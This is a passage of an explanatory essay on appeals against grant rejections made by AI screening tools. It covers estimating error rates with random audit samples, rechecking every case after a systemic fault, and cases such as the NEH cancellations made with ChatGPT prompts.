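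Most of that argument still applies when a tool makes the judgement. Human reviewers would disagree about AI-rejected proposals too, and appeals could use up the time that the tool saved. If a tool rejects 250 of 500 proposals, each of which would have needed three reviews, it saves 750 reviews. If 60% of the rejected applicants then ask for a full human review, the funder needs 450 of those reviews after all. A defender of the limit could add that if the tool agreed with a large panel of experts more closely than single reviewers do, an appeal to one reviewer would replace a better judgement with a worse one.

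Funders refuse to reopen scientific judgements largely out of respect for expertise. Staff who handle complaints know less about the science than the panel did, so they check only the procedure. If AI alone rejected the proposal, there is no expert judgement to defer to, and an appeal on merit would be the proposal's first human assessment.

Procedural complaints also become hard to separate from disputes about merit. If a tool reads a sample of 400 people as 40, NIH's ground of factual error would fit well. But an applicant could also argue that a language model never has suitable expertise, which would open every AI rejection to appeal. Bias, by contrast, would be hard to prove, because a single applicant can't show any favouring of famous universities without the funder's test results.

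Keeping the limit on appeals makes sense where a qualified person has read the proposal and reached an independent view. Where nobody has, the funder should have a person assess the proposal, preferably before rejecting it, because an assessment on request helps only the applicants who ask. Where the law on automated decisions gives applicants a right to human intervention, the funder can't refuse it by calling its decision final.

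The "la Caixa" Foundation is a harder case because two people check every flagged proposal, though less thoroughly than a peer reviewer would. It said in 2024 that it was exploring ways for applicants to seek redress, but its 2025 rules still allowed no appeal. Allowing appeals only for factual errors would add little work. If a third of the 76 applicants rejected in 2025 had appealed, the foundation would have had about 25 complaints to examine. That seems reasonable now that a rejected applicant loses two rounds.

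### What appeals reveal about a tool

A successful appeal can reveal a mistake that validation missed, especially an unusual one that nobody thought to test for. Appeals are much less useful for estimating how often a tool is wrong, because applicants who appeal aren't a random sample.

Suppose a tool rejects 200 proposals, 20 applicants appeal, and new reviewers uphold four of the appeals. The appeal success rate is 20%, but the share of all 200 rejections that were wrong could be much lower or higher. If only applicants with excellent proposals appealed, those four could be the only mistakes, and the error rate would be 2%. If mostly senior researchers appealed, many good proposals from junior colleagues could be among the other 180. Appeals also miss faults that applicants can't see, such as a table that the software scrambled while extracting the text. If applicants don't know that a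 tool rejected their proposals, a lack of complaints is not evidence that the tool is accurate.

Checking every rejection avoids this problem. If the "la Caixa" Foundation had waited for complaints about its 122 flags in 2025, and a tenth of the applicants had complained, it could have reinstated at most 12 proposals, instead of the 46 its checkers reinstated.

A funder that can't check every rejection can add a random sample to the appeals. In the invented example, it would pick 20 of the 180 applicants who didn't appeal and mix their proposals with the appeals, without telling the reviewers which is which. If one of those 20 turns out to be a mistake, the estimated total is

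4 + 180 × 1/20 = 13 mistakes, or 6.5% of the 200 rejections.

The sample is so small that the true total could be anywhere from 5 to about 49. This range is still more informative than the 20% success rate alone, and a larger sample would narrow it. The comparison can also show which applicants don't appeal. If most mistakes in the random sample affect early-career researchers, the funder should make appealing easier for them.

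### When one fault means checking every case

A fault in a scoring tool can affect every proposal with the feature that triggers it, including those from applicants who never complained, whereas a human reviewer's misreading usually affects only one proposal. If a funder corrects only the score that was successfully appealed, it leaves the other applicants with results it now knows to be unreliable.

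An appeal might reveal that the software dropped the last pages of a proposal laid out in two columns. If the funder has kept an audit trail, it can search for every file whose extracted text was too short. Suppose it finds 30 among 500 proposals, of which the tool rejected 18 and passed 12. Staff should score all 30 again with the full text and have people read any of the 18 that still fail. The 12 that passed can stay in the competition because reviewers will read them in full. If the tool had chosen the winners instead of screening applications, the funder would have to reconsider the 12 as well, since one of them might have taken a grant from a better proposal.

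The funder should notify all affected applicants, extend their appeal deadlines, and lift any ban on reapplying. It should also correct the records before using them to retrain the tool.

Sometimes the fault is in the prompt, as in a US case about grants that had already been awarded. In April 2025 the National Endowment for the Humanities cancelled more than 1,400 grants, and scholarly societies and authors sued. Evidence filed in the federal court in New York showed that staff of the Department of Government Efficiency had pasted short descriptions of grants into ChatGPT and asked for a yes or no with a very brief reason. They asked whether each grant related in any way to diversity, equity and inclusion, and ChatGPT answered yes for a museum's new heating and air-conditioning system.

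The prompt was a bigger problem than that absurd answer. It didn't define the category and was broad enough to cover almost anything, so every answer to it was suspect, even the plausible ones. The cancellation letters didn't mention ChatGPT, so grant holders couldn't have challenged the prompt in an ordinary appeal. It came to light only because the lawsuit forced the government to hand over documents and make staff testify.

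When a fault affects every application, such as a funder's failure to provide the human review it promised, the funder has to reassess the whole call. CRANE was right to include the proposals that its tool had passed. A panel ranks proposals against one another, and it can't do so fairly if half have reviews from August and the rest have reviews written in October, after a public row. The new reviewers shouldn't know which half a proposal came from, because they might trust the AI's verdict or, out of sympathy, favour the proposals it hadn't passed.

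CRANE could also use the reassessment to test its tool. It promised to keep a record of its decision-making until March 2030, and if that record includes the AI's verdicts, CRANE can count how many of the new winners the tool had rejected. Suppose the panel funds 12 projects. If the tool was no better than a coin toss, about six of them should come from the half that it rejected, and there would be only about a 7% chance of three or fewer. If none did, that would be strong evidence that the tool could recognise good proposals, but CRANE should still have told applicants that nobody would read their proposals.
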